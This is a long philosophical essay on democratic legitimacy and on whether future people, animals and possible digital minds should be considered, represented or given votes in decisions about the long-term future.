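# Democratic legitimacy and the representation of all moral patients in decisions about the long-term future

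## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Democratic legitimacy is the right to rule that a government gets from a fair procedure in which those it rules have an equal say. Many beings whose lives its decisions may affect have no say, including people not yet born, animals, and possibly digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated brains that are serious candidates for mattering morally in their own right. Political philosophers have long asked what present citizens owe to the next few generations. Newer work extends this question to the much longer term and to beings other than humans, which raises the difficulty of who should decide.

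The difficulty is greatest for decisions about institutions. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, set out the case for institutional longtermism, the view that anyone judging institutions should often give significant weight to their very long-term effects. States control enormous amounts of money and force, and institutions that work tend to perpetuate themselves. The US Constitution still constrains American decisions, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions that colonisers set up. Schmidt and Barrett think the case is stronger for the next few thousand years than for the next few million, where it depends on contested assumptions about population ethics and extinction risk. Even within a few thousand years, these decisions could affect a great many beings who had no part in making them.

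### The dilemma as an argument

In informal debate about the long-term future, people describe the difficulty as a choice between two outcomes. In one, ordinary political coalitions muddle through the big decisions as they usually do, and overlook vast numbers of moral patients, that is, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake, whether or not they can reason, vote or hold duties. In the other, a small group takes power and sees to it that every moral patient has representation, but the group lacks restraint and stamps its own views on the future. That is a quick sketch, and it leaves out most of the steps. With the steps put in, the reasoning runs:

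1. Political decisions will shape the lives of many moral patients who have no vote. (Empirical, given a moral view about which beings count.)
2. Voters, and the politicians who answer to them, give those patients little weight. (Empirical.)
3. Some of these decisions will be impossible, or nearly so, to undo for a very long time. (Empirical.)
4. It is a grave wrong to settle the lives of moral patients in this lasting way while giving their interests little weight. (Moral.)
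5. A group strong enough to override voters on the patients' behalf escapes the voters' control. (Empirical, and close to true by definition.)
6. A group outside anyone's control may make serious mistakes, or serve itself, and then keep the results in place. (Empirical.)
7. Such a group wrongs the people it rules by denying them an equal say, and if it fixes its mistakes in place it wrongs many others as well. (Moral.)

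So each route, rule by ordinary majorities and guardian rule by the small group, carries a risk of lasting wrong.

A reader can reject parts of this argument and still take it seriously. Someone who thinks animals do not matter can apply it to future people alone. Someone who values an equal say only for its good results can drop the first half of premise 7 and still worry about uncorrected mistakes. The argument depends more on the claim that voters give these patients little weight, because if that is false, the majority route is not especially dangerous and the guardians are unnecessary.

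In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) raise a concern related to the worry about guardians. They argue that utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions dominate the study of existential risk, and that researchers in the field often speak of humanity as a whole even though most people do not share those values. They are criticising a research field, which cannot override anyone's vote, so their argument is weak evidence about how guardians would behave in office, though somewhat better evidence about who would be likely to apply for the role.

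The two routes are not the only logically possible options. Voters might come to care, which is why one proposed remedy is to persuade them before anything irreversible happens. A legislature could seat a proxy, a person or body that speaks or votes for beings who cannot do so themselves, and keep the power to dismiss it. A group might have the power to delay decisions but not to make them. The two routes are also not cleanly separate, since a majority can vote guardians into office and a small elite can ignore animals as thoroughly as any electorate.

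Still, a milder version of the dilemma tends to arise within the compromises. A proxy will change little if an indifferent majority can overrule or dismiss it, but giving it a veto that no majority can lift begins to look like guardian rule. The dilemma is probably best read as a question of degree, about how much power to give to whom, for how long, and whether any arrangement keeps both risks tolerable.

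### Patients, agents and an equal say

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters, at least to some degree, for its own sake. On one reading of Kant, people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit could lead them to mistreat humans. Such a rule benefits animals but does not treat them as moral patients, because it protects them for the sake of humans.

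A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and deserve praise or blame for what it does. Most human adults are both moral agents and moral patients. A newborn is only a patient, and few people think it is acceptable to ignore it because it can't vote. But a newborn usually has adults around who vote, and unlike a hen, it will probably grow up to vote.

Moral status does not by itself settle how much a being counts. Utilitarians put the welfare of every moral patient into one calculation. Some other philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees. In their view, the highest degree, full moral status, brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it. Some of them add strong reasons to aid the being and treat it fairly. On such a view, a farmer dividing feed need not worry about fairness among the cows, though the cows may still be moral patients.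 Two guardians could therefore agree on which beings are moral patients and still write very different laws.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a method of collective decision-making marked by "a kind of equality among the participants" at an essential stage. This equality can be limited to one vote each at an election, or it can extend to the debate and coalition-building before the vote. In either case, the core idea is equal influence for participants. Hens and people who will be born in 2300 take part at no stage, so the definition doesn't cover them.

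Philosophers value equal influence for different reasons, which bear differently on the two routes. John Stuart Mill argued that when every subject has a share of power, rulers have to consider a wider range of interests. After African Americans regained the vote in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state. If votes protect interests in this way, those without votes lack that protection, which lends some indirect support to premise 2.

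Thomas Christiano's argument for giving people an equal say rests on more than good results. He argues that people have biased and unreliable views of one another's interests, and that each person has a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat them as an equal. When people disagree about how to shape a shared society, he holds, only an equal say can meet that interest. Niko Kolodny argues that people with greater power over the use of force have a superior social status because of it. Both arguments count against rule by guardians, even kind and well-informed ones. Their implications for animals are less clear. A hen presumably has no interest in seeing that it has equal standing, but the point about bias still applies, and is probably stronger across species than between neighbours.

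### Three accounts of legitimacy

In Max Weber's sociology, a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe in its authority. The dilemma concerns legitimacy in the normative sense, in which a legitimate government actually has a right to rule. A council of guardians that used propaganda to convince its subjects of its authority might be legitimate only in Weber's sense.

Legitimacy also differs from justice, since a fair procedure can produce an unjust law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Philip Pettit, a state can also be illegitimate because it imposes a just order in an improper way. If Pettit's distinction is extended to animals, a majority that votes to ignore them may have the right to rule but use it unjustly, while guardians who protect them may act justly without having that right. John Rawls held that just institutions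 are necessarily legitimate, so a Rawlsian who thinks the guardians are illegitimate must also call their regime unjust, however well the animals fare under it.

What gives a government the right to rule? Schmidt and Barrett sort the common answers into three.

The oldest of these accounts bases legitimacy on consent. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting, though the consent may be tacit, and John Simmons still makes a state's legitimacy depend on the actual consent of its citizens. Guardians who override voters plainly lack this consent. On a strict reading, almost every existing state lacks it too, and David Hume objected that states have nearly always arisen from violence. Animals cannot consent to a constitution, and future people cannot consent to what present states do, although hypothetical consent might stand in for theirs. The consent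 account therefore counts against rule by guardians but gives little support to majority rule.

A second answer, rooted in Rousseau and recently defended by Christiano, is that political decisions are legitimate when they result from a fair democratic procedure. This account underlies the phrase "democratic legitimacy", and it makes the dilemma sharpest because the majority seems to follow such a procedure and the guardians do not. But the procedure is fair only if it includes the whole demos, meaning everyone entitled to participate or be represented in a democratic decision. If future people belong to the demos, a parliament that leaves them out is not following a fair procedure, and legitimacy might then require longtermist institutions, which it had seemed to forbid.

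On the third account, public justification, a state must be able to justify its constitution or laws to all the reasonable people it rules, despite their different values. Rawls applied this test to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, where he wanted arguments not to rely on controversial moral or religious doctrines. This is a problem for anyone who speaks for animals or digital minds, because the case for protecting them often rests on a disputed theory of consciousness or moral status. A constitutional clause protecting digital minds, or one declaring them property, could win 60% of the vote and still fail this test.

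Schmidt and Barrett find a stark tension between legitimacy and longtermism on all three accounts of legitimacy, since citizens do not generally consent to, vote for or agree with longtermist priorities. They think the tension can be reduced, partly because work against extinction risks may be easy to justify to the public when the same risks threaten people now alive. They also cite a survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter in which most legal professionals and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. Schmidt and Barrett call this support tentative, and people who agree with a general statement may not vote for a costly law. The support is also for protecting future humans, so it does little to justify representing other animals, such as hens.

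Would-be guardians could appeal to rival theories of legitimacy. Jeremy Bentham tied a law's legitimacy to its contribution to the citizens' happiness, and Plato wanted philosopher-kings to rule because most people lack the talent for it. If we accept a theory of this kind and extend it to all moral patients, guardians who govern well enough have the right to govern. That leaves the simpler problem that they might govern badly.

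### Future people, animals and digital minds

The beings without a vote differ from one another in ways that matter for the argument.

| | Do they exist now? | Can they state their interests? | Will they one day vote? | Do people agree that they are moral patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | No | Not yet | Most will, if democracy lasts, but after the decision | Widely, with disputes over how much they count |
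| Animals | Many do | Not in words, though behaviour is some evidence | No | Increasingly among philosophers, with disputes over basis and degree |
| Digital minds | Disputed | Perhaps fluently, but their words are poor evidence | Depends on future law | No |

Future people will be able to speak for themselves, but too late to influence the decision in question. They can repeal an ordinary bad law, but they should worry about laws they cannot repeal and damage they cannot repair, so it matters a great deal to them whether decisions are reversible.

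Reversibility matters less for animals than the argument suggests. Animals will never vote, so a bad law can keep harming them for as long as voters are indifferent, even without lock-in (a state in which values, rules or rulers become extremely hard to change for a very long time). Gruen (2003), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, reports that a growing number of philosophers think the differences between humans and other animals do not justify denying animals moral consideration. There is still disagreement about what that consideration involves, and no consensus on the moral status even of great apes.

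The doubt is greater for digital minds. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* defines a digital mind as a system with enough evidence of moral patienthood to deserve some consideration as a precaution, and an AI moral patient as a system that does matter for its own sake, whatever the evidence. The essay compares the precaution to how a doctor should treat a person in a coma. A doctor who does not know whether the patient can suffer should still not inject a drug that would cause agony if the patient could. The essay puts the probability that AI moral patients are possible at about 70%.

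For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind more narrowly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimates were 90% that such systems are possible in principle, 20% that someone will have created one by 2030, and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already find digital minds plausible or important. Anil Seth is far more doubtful, arguing that consciousness belongs to living biological systems and not to computation. Derek Shiller projects that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by the early 2030s. The newsletter *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* covers both views.

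Digital minds might be able to speak for themselves, unlike hens, but this would help them less than one might hope, because a legislature could not simply trust what they said. Most of the survey's participants expected a sizable number of digital minds to claim experience or ask for legal protection. They also expected a minority of systems without experience to claim it falsely, and a minority of real digital minds to deny having any. The participants broadly expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare, and to offer moderate support for basic protections but limited support for full civil rights in the first decade. In effect, they predicted that premise 2 will hold for digital minds, which may not exist yet. Voting rights would create a further problem, because an owner who can easily copy a digital mind could also copy its vote.

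### The settlement charter

In an invented case that involves all of these beings, an elected assembly must adopt a charter for a group of space settlements. The settlers will raise animals for food and rely on AI systems to manage the air, water and accounts. These digital workers sometimes object to being deleted, and nobody knows whether their objections express any real feeling or preference. Once the first ships leave, any amendment will need every settlement's agreement, so the charter will be nearly impossible to change.

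The assembly has two drafts. The majority coalition wrote the first during months of bargaining over taxes and mining rights. It classes animals and digital workers as property, mostly because nobody involved had a reason to class them otherwise. A group of ethicists wrote the second, which creates a council of nine with the power to strike down any settlement law that harms a moral patient. The council chooses its own successors. Its first members are sincere and may well be right about the hens. But if they are also certain that the digital workers feel nothing, and are wrong, no later vote could correct them.

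Small changes to the case affect the premises differently. Letting a simple majority of settlers amend the charter would resolve most of the settlers' grandchildren's complaint against the coalition's draft, but none of the hens' complaint. If the nine had to stand for election, settlers who wanted cheap eggs could vote them out. The assembly could also refuse both drafts, but then the first settlers would write their own rules on arrival, with the animals and the digital workers already aboard.

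## Who has a claim to be counted in a democracy

Any democracy needs a demos, which, as Bowman writes in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), should contain all and only those entitled to be part of it. No vote can identify them without presupposing an answer, because somebody must first decide who takes part in the vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Suppose the assembly that has to adopt the settlement charter held a vote on who should have a say in it. Letting only its members vote would assume that the settlers' grandchildren, the hens and the digital workers have no place in that decision, while seating a proxy for the hens would assume that the hens do. An earlier vote on the make-up of the electorate would raise the same difficulty.

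Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost entirely neglected the problem of who should be included in a democracy. F. G. Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory cannot solve this problem, because democracy is a method for groups to make decisions, and a group must already exist to use it. Whelan admitted that this casts some doubt on democratic procedures, since their results partly depend on earlier, undemocratic decisions about who belongs.

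In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö credits Gustaf Arrhenius with the argument that a theory of democracy can set out an ideal of who should take part, and that we can judge a state by how close it comes to that ideal, however it got its borders. This seems right, since we can say what a fair trial is without holding one. Tännsjö also suggests a practical procedure in which fifteen people picked at random choose the founders who will write the constitution, but someone would first have to decide who is included in the draw.

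The reply deals with the logical puzzle but leaves a political problem. People who already have the vote usually decide whether to extend it, and each new voter dilutes their power. In a chapter of the volume Bowman edited, Robert Goodin recalls the campaign for Britain's Reform Act of 1832. A radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, trusted that the middle classes would help workers win the vote once they had it themselves. Instead, the middle classes began conserving the institutions they had been attacking. Unlike hens and unborn people, the workers could keep campaigning.

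### Affected or subjected

Most attempts to state the ideal use one of two principles. The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects belongs in its demos. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) cites an earlier version in Justinian's law code, which held that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but it troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his own people should vote in US elections because American politics affected them so profoundly.

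Who should be counted depends on what "affects" means. Cruz (2018), in *The Case for Democratic Patients*, discusses three versions that Goodin considered. If the demos is everyone the decision actually affects, nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the decision has had its effects, but the decision depends on who is on the roll. If the demos is everyone the decision could possibly affect, people planning a hospital must consider every builder who might get hurt on the site, and also everyone the hospital would have treated if they reject it. Goodin called the result a "genuinely global, timeless democracy". Fung and Gray report that he embraces it, and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. Cruz prefers a third version, which includes only those the decision will probably affect. This is still very wide, because a modern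 state makes so many decisions that almost any being with interests will probably be affected by some of them.

The all-subjected principle holds that everyone whom a decision binds or coerces belongs in its demos. It starts from the fact that governments command us and can use force if we disobey, which sets them apart from the many other things that affect our lives. Fung and Gray trace to Locke and Rousseau the idea that citizens' political rights must justify this power to coerce. If an American tariff ruins a coffee grower in Kenya, the grower has a claim under the all-affected principle but probably not under the all-subjected principle, since the tariff does not order the grower to do anything.

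This principle looks closer to how states now define their electorates, though Goodin argues that it too would expand them substantially. He and Arrhenius have considered several definitions of who is "subject" to a law and rejected them all. David Miller criticises both principles and would start instead from the values that democracy serves, especially political equality and solidarity. Neither principle is settled, but they are the best-developed tests available, and they give surprisingly different results for beings who cannot vote.

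### Do our decisions affect future people?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it. Future people seem to qualify, since carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet when they are alive. But they cannot take part, so Tännsjö thinks the principle would be impossible to satisfy if it covered them. He also rejects including only those who are able to take part, because that would bias the decision in their favour, and he suggests it might be better to include nobody. He avoids the problem by denying that major political decisions affect people who will live several generations from now.

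The denial rests on the non-identity problem, which Thomas Schwartz and Derek Parfit made famous. Who is born depends on which people have children together and exactly when they conceive. A large change in economic policy alters where people work and whom they meet, and so, over time, which children are born. Parfit thought it plausible that, after three centuries, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy.

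Tännsjö considers whether our decision affects three groups of future people, in the ordinary sense of "affect". "Necessary" people will exist whichever way the decision goes. He thinks there will be hardly any of them after a couple of generations, and those few will probably live so far from the rest of the world that the decision scarcely affects them. "Actual" people will exist because of what we decide. A different decision would not have given them better lives, because other people would have lived in their place. "Merely possible" people would have existed if we had decided differently, and failing to create someone is hardly a way of affecting them. He concludes that, in this ordinary sense, our decision affects nobody in the further future.

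A natural objection, which people have raised with Tännsjö at conferences, is that whoever lives near a badly built nuclear waste store will surely have an interest in not being poisoned, and we can know this without knowing their names. Tännsjö answers that these people would not have existed without the policy that produced the store, so those whose lives are worth living have no reason of their own to wish we had chosen otherwise. He agrees that building the store may be wrong, but holds that it would not wrong anyone in particular. He thinks a theory that treats democracy as fairly adding up people's interests cannot account for such wrongs.

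The argument does not apply to people already born, and it has little force for those born soon. Joel Feinberg imagined a man who hides a bomb in a kindergarten, set to explode in six years. It kills five-year-olds who did not exist when he hid it, and it would be absurd to say he did not affect them. Tännsjö accepts that an individual can harm future people in this way, for instance by hiding a can of poisoned food, but he thinks such cases have little bearing on politics.

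The argument would also exclude more beings than its proponents may want. If the non-identity problem excludes future people from the demos, it also excludes nearly all the hens that a law on cages will ever govern. A hen that hatches ten years from now will exist because of the egg trade of that time, and the law will change which hens farmers breed. The same goes for digital minds, whose makers decide which of them to create. Anyone who thinks a cage law affects the hens in the cages has a reason to distrust the argument about people too.

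We could broaden the word "affect" so that creating someone with a good life benefits them and creating someone with a terrible life harms them. Tännsjö tests this idea with a choice between creating ten billion very happy people and creating eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If we seat representatives only for those who will actually exist, they will approve whatever we choose, so they give us no guidance. If we seat representatives for everyone who might exist, the eleven billion outvote the ten billion. Giving more votes to those with more at stake reverses that result, but a large enough population with lives barely worth living would still win. The procedure ends up working like total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of welfare. Arrhenius reaches a similar result for some versions of the principle.

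Tännsjö is a total utilitarian and does not mind, but he expects that many people would. He recommends that, for decisions about the future, we treat democracy as a way of finding the right answer to a moral question rather than a way of adding up interests. That may be good philosophy, but it leaves future people dependent on the conscience of present voters, which is the danger described in premise 2 of the dilemma.

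### Do our laws rule future people?

The all-subjected principle avoids the non-identity problem because people can be subject to a law without being worse off than they would otherwise have been. You may owe your existence to a constitution that caused your grandparents to meet, but the police will still enforce it against you. So future people seem to have a claim to inclusion if they are subject to present laws.

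Ludvig Beckman says that future people do not have a claim to be counted in today's democracies. The simplest form of his argument, which Schmidt and Barrett report, is that future people can repeal or modify the laws we pass now. If one of our laws is still in force in two hundred years, it will be because the people living then have kept it, and in that sense they will be ruling themselves.

Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, replies to Axel Gosseries, who has argued that present decisions do govern future people. Beckman answers that imposing a burden on someone is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. If we empty an aquifer, we leave our descendants short of water, but we do not tell them to do anything. Beckman gives more weight to de facto authority, which is roughly the power to get people to comply in practice, and he thinks one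 generation is unlikely ever to have it over a later one. This matters because, as Gosseries puts it in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, government by the people may be required only where there is government of the people. If that is right and we do not govern future people, then leaving them out is not a democratic failing.

Tyler John disagrees in *Chronopolitanism* (2022), a dissertation on political inclusion and the distant future. According to Schmidt and Barrett's summary, John starts from the observation that rulers owe legitimacy to the people they rule because of the relation between them. Theorists dispute whether the relation that matters is coercion, domination or subordination, but John claims that, whichever it is, it also holds between generations.

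Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) propose that the dead coerce people through living officials. Past generations subject later ones to law, they argue, when the earlier lawmakers meant to guide later behaviour, later officials treat the inherited rules as reasons to act, and those officials can enforce them. This seems to happen when a judge strikes down a popular statute because a two-century-old clause forbids it.

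As Beckman could point out, the judge and her colleagues are free, as a group, to stop obeying the clause. But the citizen before her is not free to do so, and future people can repeal the clause only by acting together.

How easily future people can act together depends on the kind of decision they inherit. Beckman's argument is strong if a simple majority can repeal a law. It is weaker if repeal requires a supermajority, because most people may want to repeal the law and fail, so its survival would not be their choice. Under the settlement charter, a single settlement could block repeal against the wishes of all the others. The argument from de facto authority is stronger here, because the settlers could still ignore the charter together and write a new one, as revolutionaries do.

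The founders would need a means of enforcement that doesn't depend on later generations' cooperation to defeat that version. Schmidt and Barrett mention the worry that dictators could use AI surveillance and life extension to stay in power, or that the original goals of an extremely powerful AI system could become fixed. If anything like this happened, founders could have de facto authority over people born centuries later. So Beckman's "unlikely ever" is partly a forecast about technology, and it is least secure in the cases that make the dilemma most serious.

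Physical damage such as an extinction or an empty aquifer can be permanent, but unlike a law it does not command anyone, so on Beckman's view it is a burden on future people, not a form of rule over them. If Tännsjö is also right, a government could poison a continent for ten thousand years and the people who later lived there would have no democratic complaint, because it would neither have ruled them nor, in the ordinary sense, affected them. Some readers will conclude that these people must have a different kind of complaint, while others will suspect that both principles leave something out.

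### Animals and the right to consideration

Animals alive today raise neither of these difficulties, since they already exist when the legislature acts. The main obstacle to including them may be that few theorists have thought about it. Vink (2019) gives examples in *The open society and its animals*. Bernard Crick's short introduction to democracy treats animal rights as a "big small cause", like the campaign against genetically modified food. Nadia Urbinati and Mark Warren, in a paper on representation, group speaking for animals with speaking for rainforests, spirituality or safety, and not with speaking for children. Vink points out that a pig, unlike safety, can suffer if nobody represents it.

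Vink's own argument that sentient animals belong to the demos uses ordinary democratic ideas. Sentient beings have interests because their experiences make their lives go better or worse for them. Plants and paintings have no interests, even though water may help a plant or ruin a painting. Political decisions can harm the interests of sentient animals. James Mill valued democracy because it made government reflect the interests of individuals, and the all-affected principle gives a say to those whose interests a decision affects. Neither idea gives a reason to include only humans. Vink concludes that sentient animals have what she calls a consideration right, a passive right to have their interests taken into account.

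The right Vink proposes for animals is modest and does not include the vote. She agrees with Aristotle that animals cannot act politically, and she calls them political patients, a group that also includes young children.

H. J. McCloskey and R. G. Frey denied that animals have interests. McCloskey held that a being has an interest in something only if it can be concerned about it, Frey only if it can desire it, and each thought animals lacked the required capacity. Vink relies on Alasdair Cochrane's reply that these definitions fail for humans too. A baby does not want a measles vaccine, yet vaccination is in its interest, and a smoker's desire for tobacco does not make smoking good for the smoker. Vink also considers the objections that we cannot know what animals' interests are, or that they are too simple to matter in politics. Both seem weaker, since a legislature can learn that hens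 suffer in small cages without knowing what a hen thinks about anything else, and cage size is an ordinary subject for legislation.

The all-subjected principle gives a less clear answer. If being subject to a law means being able to follow it, the principle excludes hens from the demos, but it also excludes newborn babies. If it means being exposed to force that the law authorises, hens are subject to the law about as fully as any creature could be, since property law lets their owner confine and kill them and lets the state stop anyone who tries to free them.

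### Digital minds and the case of Emma

In a chapter that Bowman summarises, Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg examine three conditions for including AI systems in the demos. The patiency condition concerns whether a system has morally important interests of its own. The agency condition concerns whether it can act as democratic participation requires. The relational condition concerns its relation to the decision, for instance whether the decision affects or binds it. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg find that AI systems as such are not excluded by either the principle of including those a decision affects or the principle of including those it binds. But a system would have to meet certain standards of both agency and patiency, and they are uncertain whether any ever will.

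One condition alone would not be enough. A driverless car adjusts its behaviour to the speed limit, so in a thin sense the law guides it, but few people would want to give it a vote. It presumably has no interests for a vote to protect. A digital mind that could suffer but could not form a view about anything would have such interests but, much like a hen, could not decide how to vote.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a system that would meet both standards. In their thought experiment, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind uses scans of thousands of volunteers to build Emma, a working computer emulation of a human brain. After long and often unpleasant training, Emma is conscious, according to the best science of the day, and her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. The company then sells her labour. She cannot vote, own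 property or make contracts of her own accord, and OpenMind does not let her develop political opinions in case they annoy customers.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including disenfranchisement. Laws and institutions shape her circumstances, and she has the capacities of a rational agent. Such agents have a strong interest in having a say over the arrangements they live under. Bradley and Saad do not predict that real systems will resemble Emma, but the case is useful because it removes the usual doubts. If she is as they describe her, it is hard to find a reason to exclude her that would not also have excluded some humans.

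OpenMind might defend itself with something like the non-identity argument, saying that Emma's life is good on balance and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad reply that a benefit to someone does not cancel a wrong to them. In an example they borrow from Eric Schwitzgebel, you cannot justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by saying that you once helped her get a bigger pay rise. The reply would also apply to future people, if having no say can wrong a person whose life is worth living.

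Giving Emma a vote would not be enough. During training, OpenMind deletes beliefs it does not like, including the belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. As long as it can do that, the company controls her vote. She would need some protection for her mind before a vote could be worth much to her.

### Consideration, representation and the vote

Emma's claim is much stronger than the one Vink makes for animals. A being may have any of three claims: to have its interests considered, to have someone represent it, or to vote. To provide consideration, a law can simply require officials to review how a decision affects certain interests, which Fung and Gray count as a weak form of influence. Representation requires a proxy, and Lawrence and Reder (2025) draw on the all-affected principle to support proxies for future generations. Whether anybody could hold such proxies to account is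 a separate problem. A vote gives weight to the being's own judgement, so it is useful only to a being that can form one.

In practice, one of these claims can be met while another is not. A parliament might study the welfare of hens carefully without having a member to represent them, or it might have such a member and outvote her every time. Emma could have an excellent human proxy and still lack what she most plausibly has a right to.

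Some theorists think democracy concerns only voting and the other things agents do. Ben Saunders argues that democracy respects people as agents, so it heeds the wishes they express and does not merely act in their interests. A smoker's vote against a tobacco tax counts in full even if the tax would benefit the smoker. Saunders writes that rule in the interests of affected patients "is not democracy, but guardianship". On this view, ignoring the interests of hens does not make a parliament undemocratic, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

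Cruz replies on behalf of "democratic patients", beings that cannot act democratically but whose interests democratic decisions affect. He begins from David Estlund's point that fairness alone cannot explain why we value democracy. A coin toss is perfectly fair, but nobody wants to settle abortion law with one, because we also want procedures that tend to reach good decisions. We respect juries, for example, even though they sometimes make mistakes, as long as their procedures limit bias and give relevant evidence a fair hearing. Cruz argues that the interests of everyone a law affects are relevant evidence about whether to pass it, so a legislature that disregards patients' interests is like a jury that refuses to look at relevant evidence. He adds that patients' interests can be considered fairly and still be outweighed by other interests.

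The analogy supports less than full membership. A court hears evidence about a victim's injuries without giving the victim a seat on the jury. Cruz needs the all-affected principle to show that patients are entitled to a hearing for their own sake, and not merely that a hearing would improve the verdict. Someone like Saunders need not accept that principle. Cruz's argument is most persuasive to readers who already value democracy partly for its results. For them, it makes a good case for consideration and a more tentative one for proxies.

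The line between agents and patients is also open to dispute. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka would count any being as a democratic agent if it can moderate its behaviour by internalised norms when it deals with others. That might include young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and some animals.

### If patients are owed justice but not inclusion

*Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (Beckman 2023) also challenges the idea that democratic legitimacy always requires including future generations. But even if Beckman is right about future people and Saunders is right about animals, it does not follow that a majority may do as it likes to them. For example, a state that builds a dam must not drown the villagers across the border, whether or not they can vote in its elections.

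Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, treats future people as "expected persons", whose probability of existing is high enough to give them rights against us now. He argues that if we spend money on trivial benefits for ourselves when it could have spared people two thousand years from now the worst of climate change, we wrong them at the moment we decide, even if a generation in between repairs the damage. Floris does not think they are our moral equals at present, so their rights are weaker than those of living people, other things being equal, though some of their rights can still override some of ours. A theory like this can give future people serious claims against us without implying anything about whether they should have seats in parliament.

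The dilemma remains on such a view, and Premise 4 still holds, because it rests on justice and not on membership of the demos. But critics could no longer charge that a majority that ignores moral patients has no right to rule. The ethicists could therefore no longer defend their council of nine as completing an electorate that had wrongly left out most of its members. (Even if they could, this would show that the assembly was defective, not that the nine had any right to replace it.) Constitutional rights and persuasion would then look like more natural remedies than reserved seats.

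Schmidt and Barrett note that many theorists think a state can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly, while few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. If harming animals and digital minds counts as acting badly in this sense, the assembly could lose its right to rule because of the coalition's charter, but that would not give the council of nine a right to rule.

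## Speaking for those who cannot speak for themselves

A member of parliament can usually claim to speak for a town because its voters chose her and can dismiss her. Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) put these two ideas, authorisation and accountability, at the centre of modern discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes authorisation as the process by which a representative gets her position, and accountability as her constituents' ability to punish her if she ignores their wishes.

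Theorists also disagree about what a representative should do once she is in office. A delegate follows her constituents' wishes, while a trustee follows her own judgement of what is best. If a town wants to keep its steelworks but its member thinks closure would be better for everyone, a delegate votes to keep it open and a trustee votes to close it. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up for their opinion. Pitkin thought both sides were partly right. She held that a representative must really act, but that the wishes of the people represented must at least potentially exist and be relevant.

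A hen cannot give instructions, so nobody can represent it as a delegate. Its proxy has to be some kind of trustee, who uses their own judgment about what is good for the hen. Edmund Burke saw himself as a trustee too, but the voters of Bristol could vote him out, whereas a hen cannot remove its proxy.

Future people cannot choose who speaks for them today, and a bad spokesman will be dead before most of them could dismiss him. They can still condemn him and perhaps repeal what he helped to pass. In *The Semi-Future Democracy*, Santos Campos (2024) suggests testing ideas about representing future people by looking backwards. We are the future people of earlier generations, so we can ask whether past dictators represented us when they spoke about their nation's future. He finds that his students often disagree about such questions, even when they all agree that we have duties to people not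 yet born.

Hens cannot choose a proxy, dismiss one or condemn one later. A digital mind like Emma, the brain emulation in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, could do all three if the law allowed it and her owner did not alter her beliefs. But a digital mind that could suffer but not form opinions would be in the same position as the hens.

A strict theorist will deny that anyone can represent a hen. Pitkin held that a representative must treat the represented as capable of action and judgement. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey (2019), in *Enfranchising the future*, add that we attribute a representative's acts to the people represented. When Congress passes a law, we say the American people have acted, but we do not say a ward has acted when a guardian signs a contract. Garcia-Godinez argues that the author of a proxy's action is whoever authorised it. If that is right, and a parliament appoints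 someone to vote for the hens, the vote is parliament's own. It might get the hens bigger cages, but it would not give them a share in governing themselves.

### What a proxy has to know

O'Neill (2001), in *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world*, observes that nonhumans and future generations cannot authorise anyone to represent them or hold their representatives accountable. According to Lancaster University course notes on the same problem, the remaining claim to speak for them rests on knowledge, as when ecologists speak on behalf of nature.

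How well we can speak for future people depends on what we are deciding. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, says we cannot be confident that people in the distant future will want national parks or need renewable fuels, but we can assume that they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air and chronic disease. Other theorists try to list interests that any future human would have, such as physiological needs or human rights. We can use such lists to rule out poisons, but not to decide how much wealth to give up for how much wilderness. A monk speaking for us in 1026 would have been right that we would want clean water, but he might have put most of his effort into endowing prayers for our souls.

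The evidence about hens is better on simple questions, but it doesn't settle trade-offs. A proxy can object to very small cages with some confidence, but would find it harder to say whether a hen is better off outdoors, where she has more space but is more exposed to foxes. A proxy for the settlement's digital workers would know less, since the workers' objections to being deleted may not express a preference. It also isn't clear whether the proxy should speak for the program or for each running copy of it.

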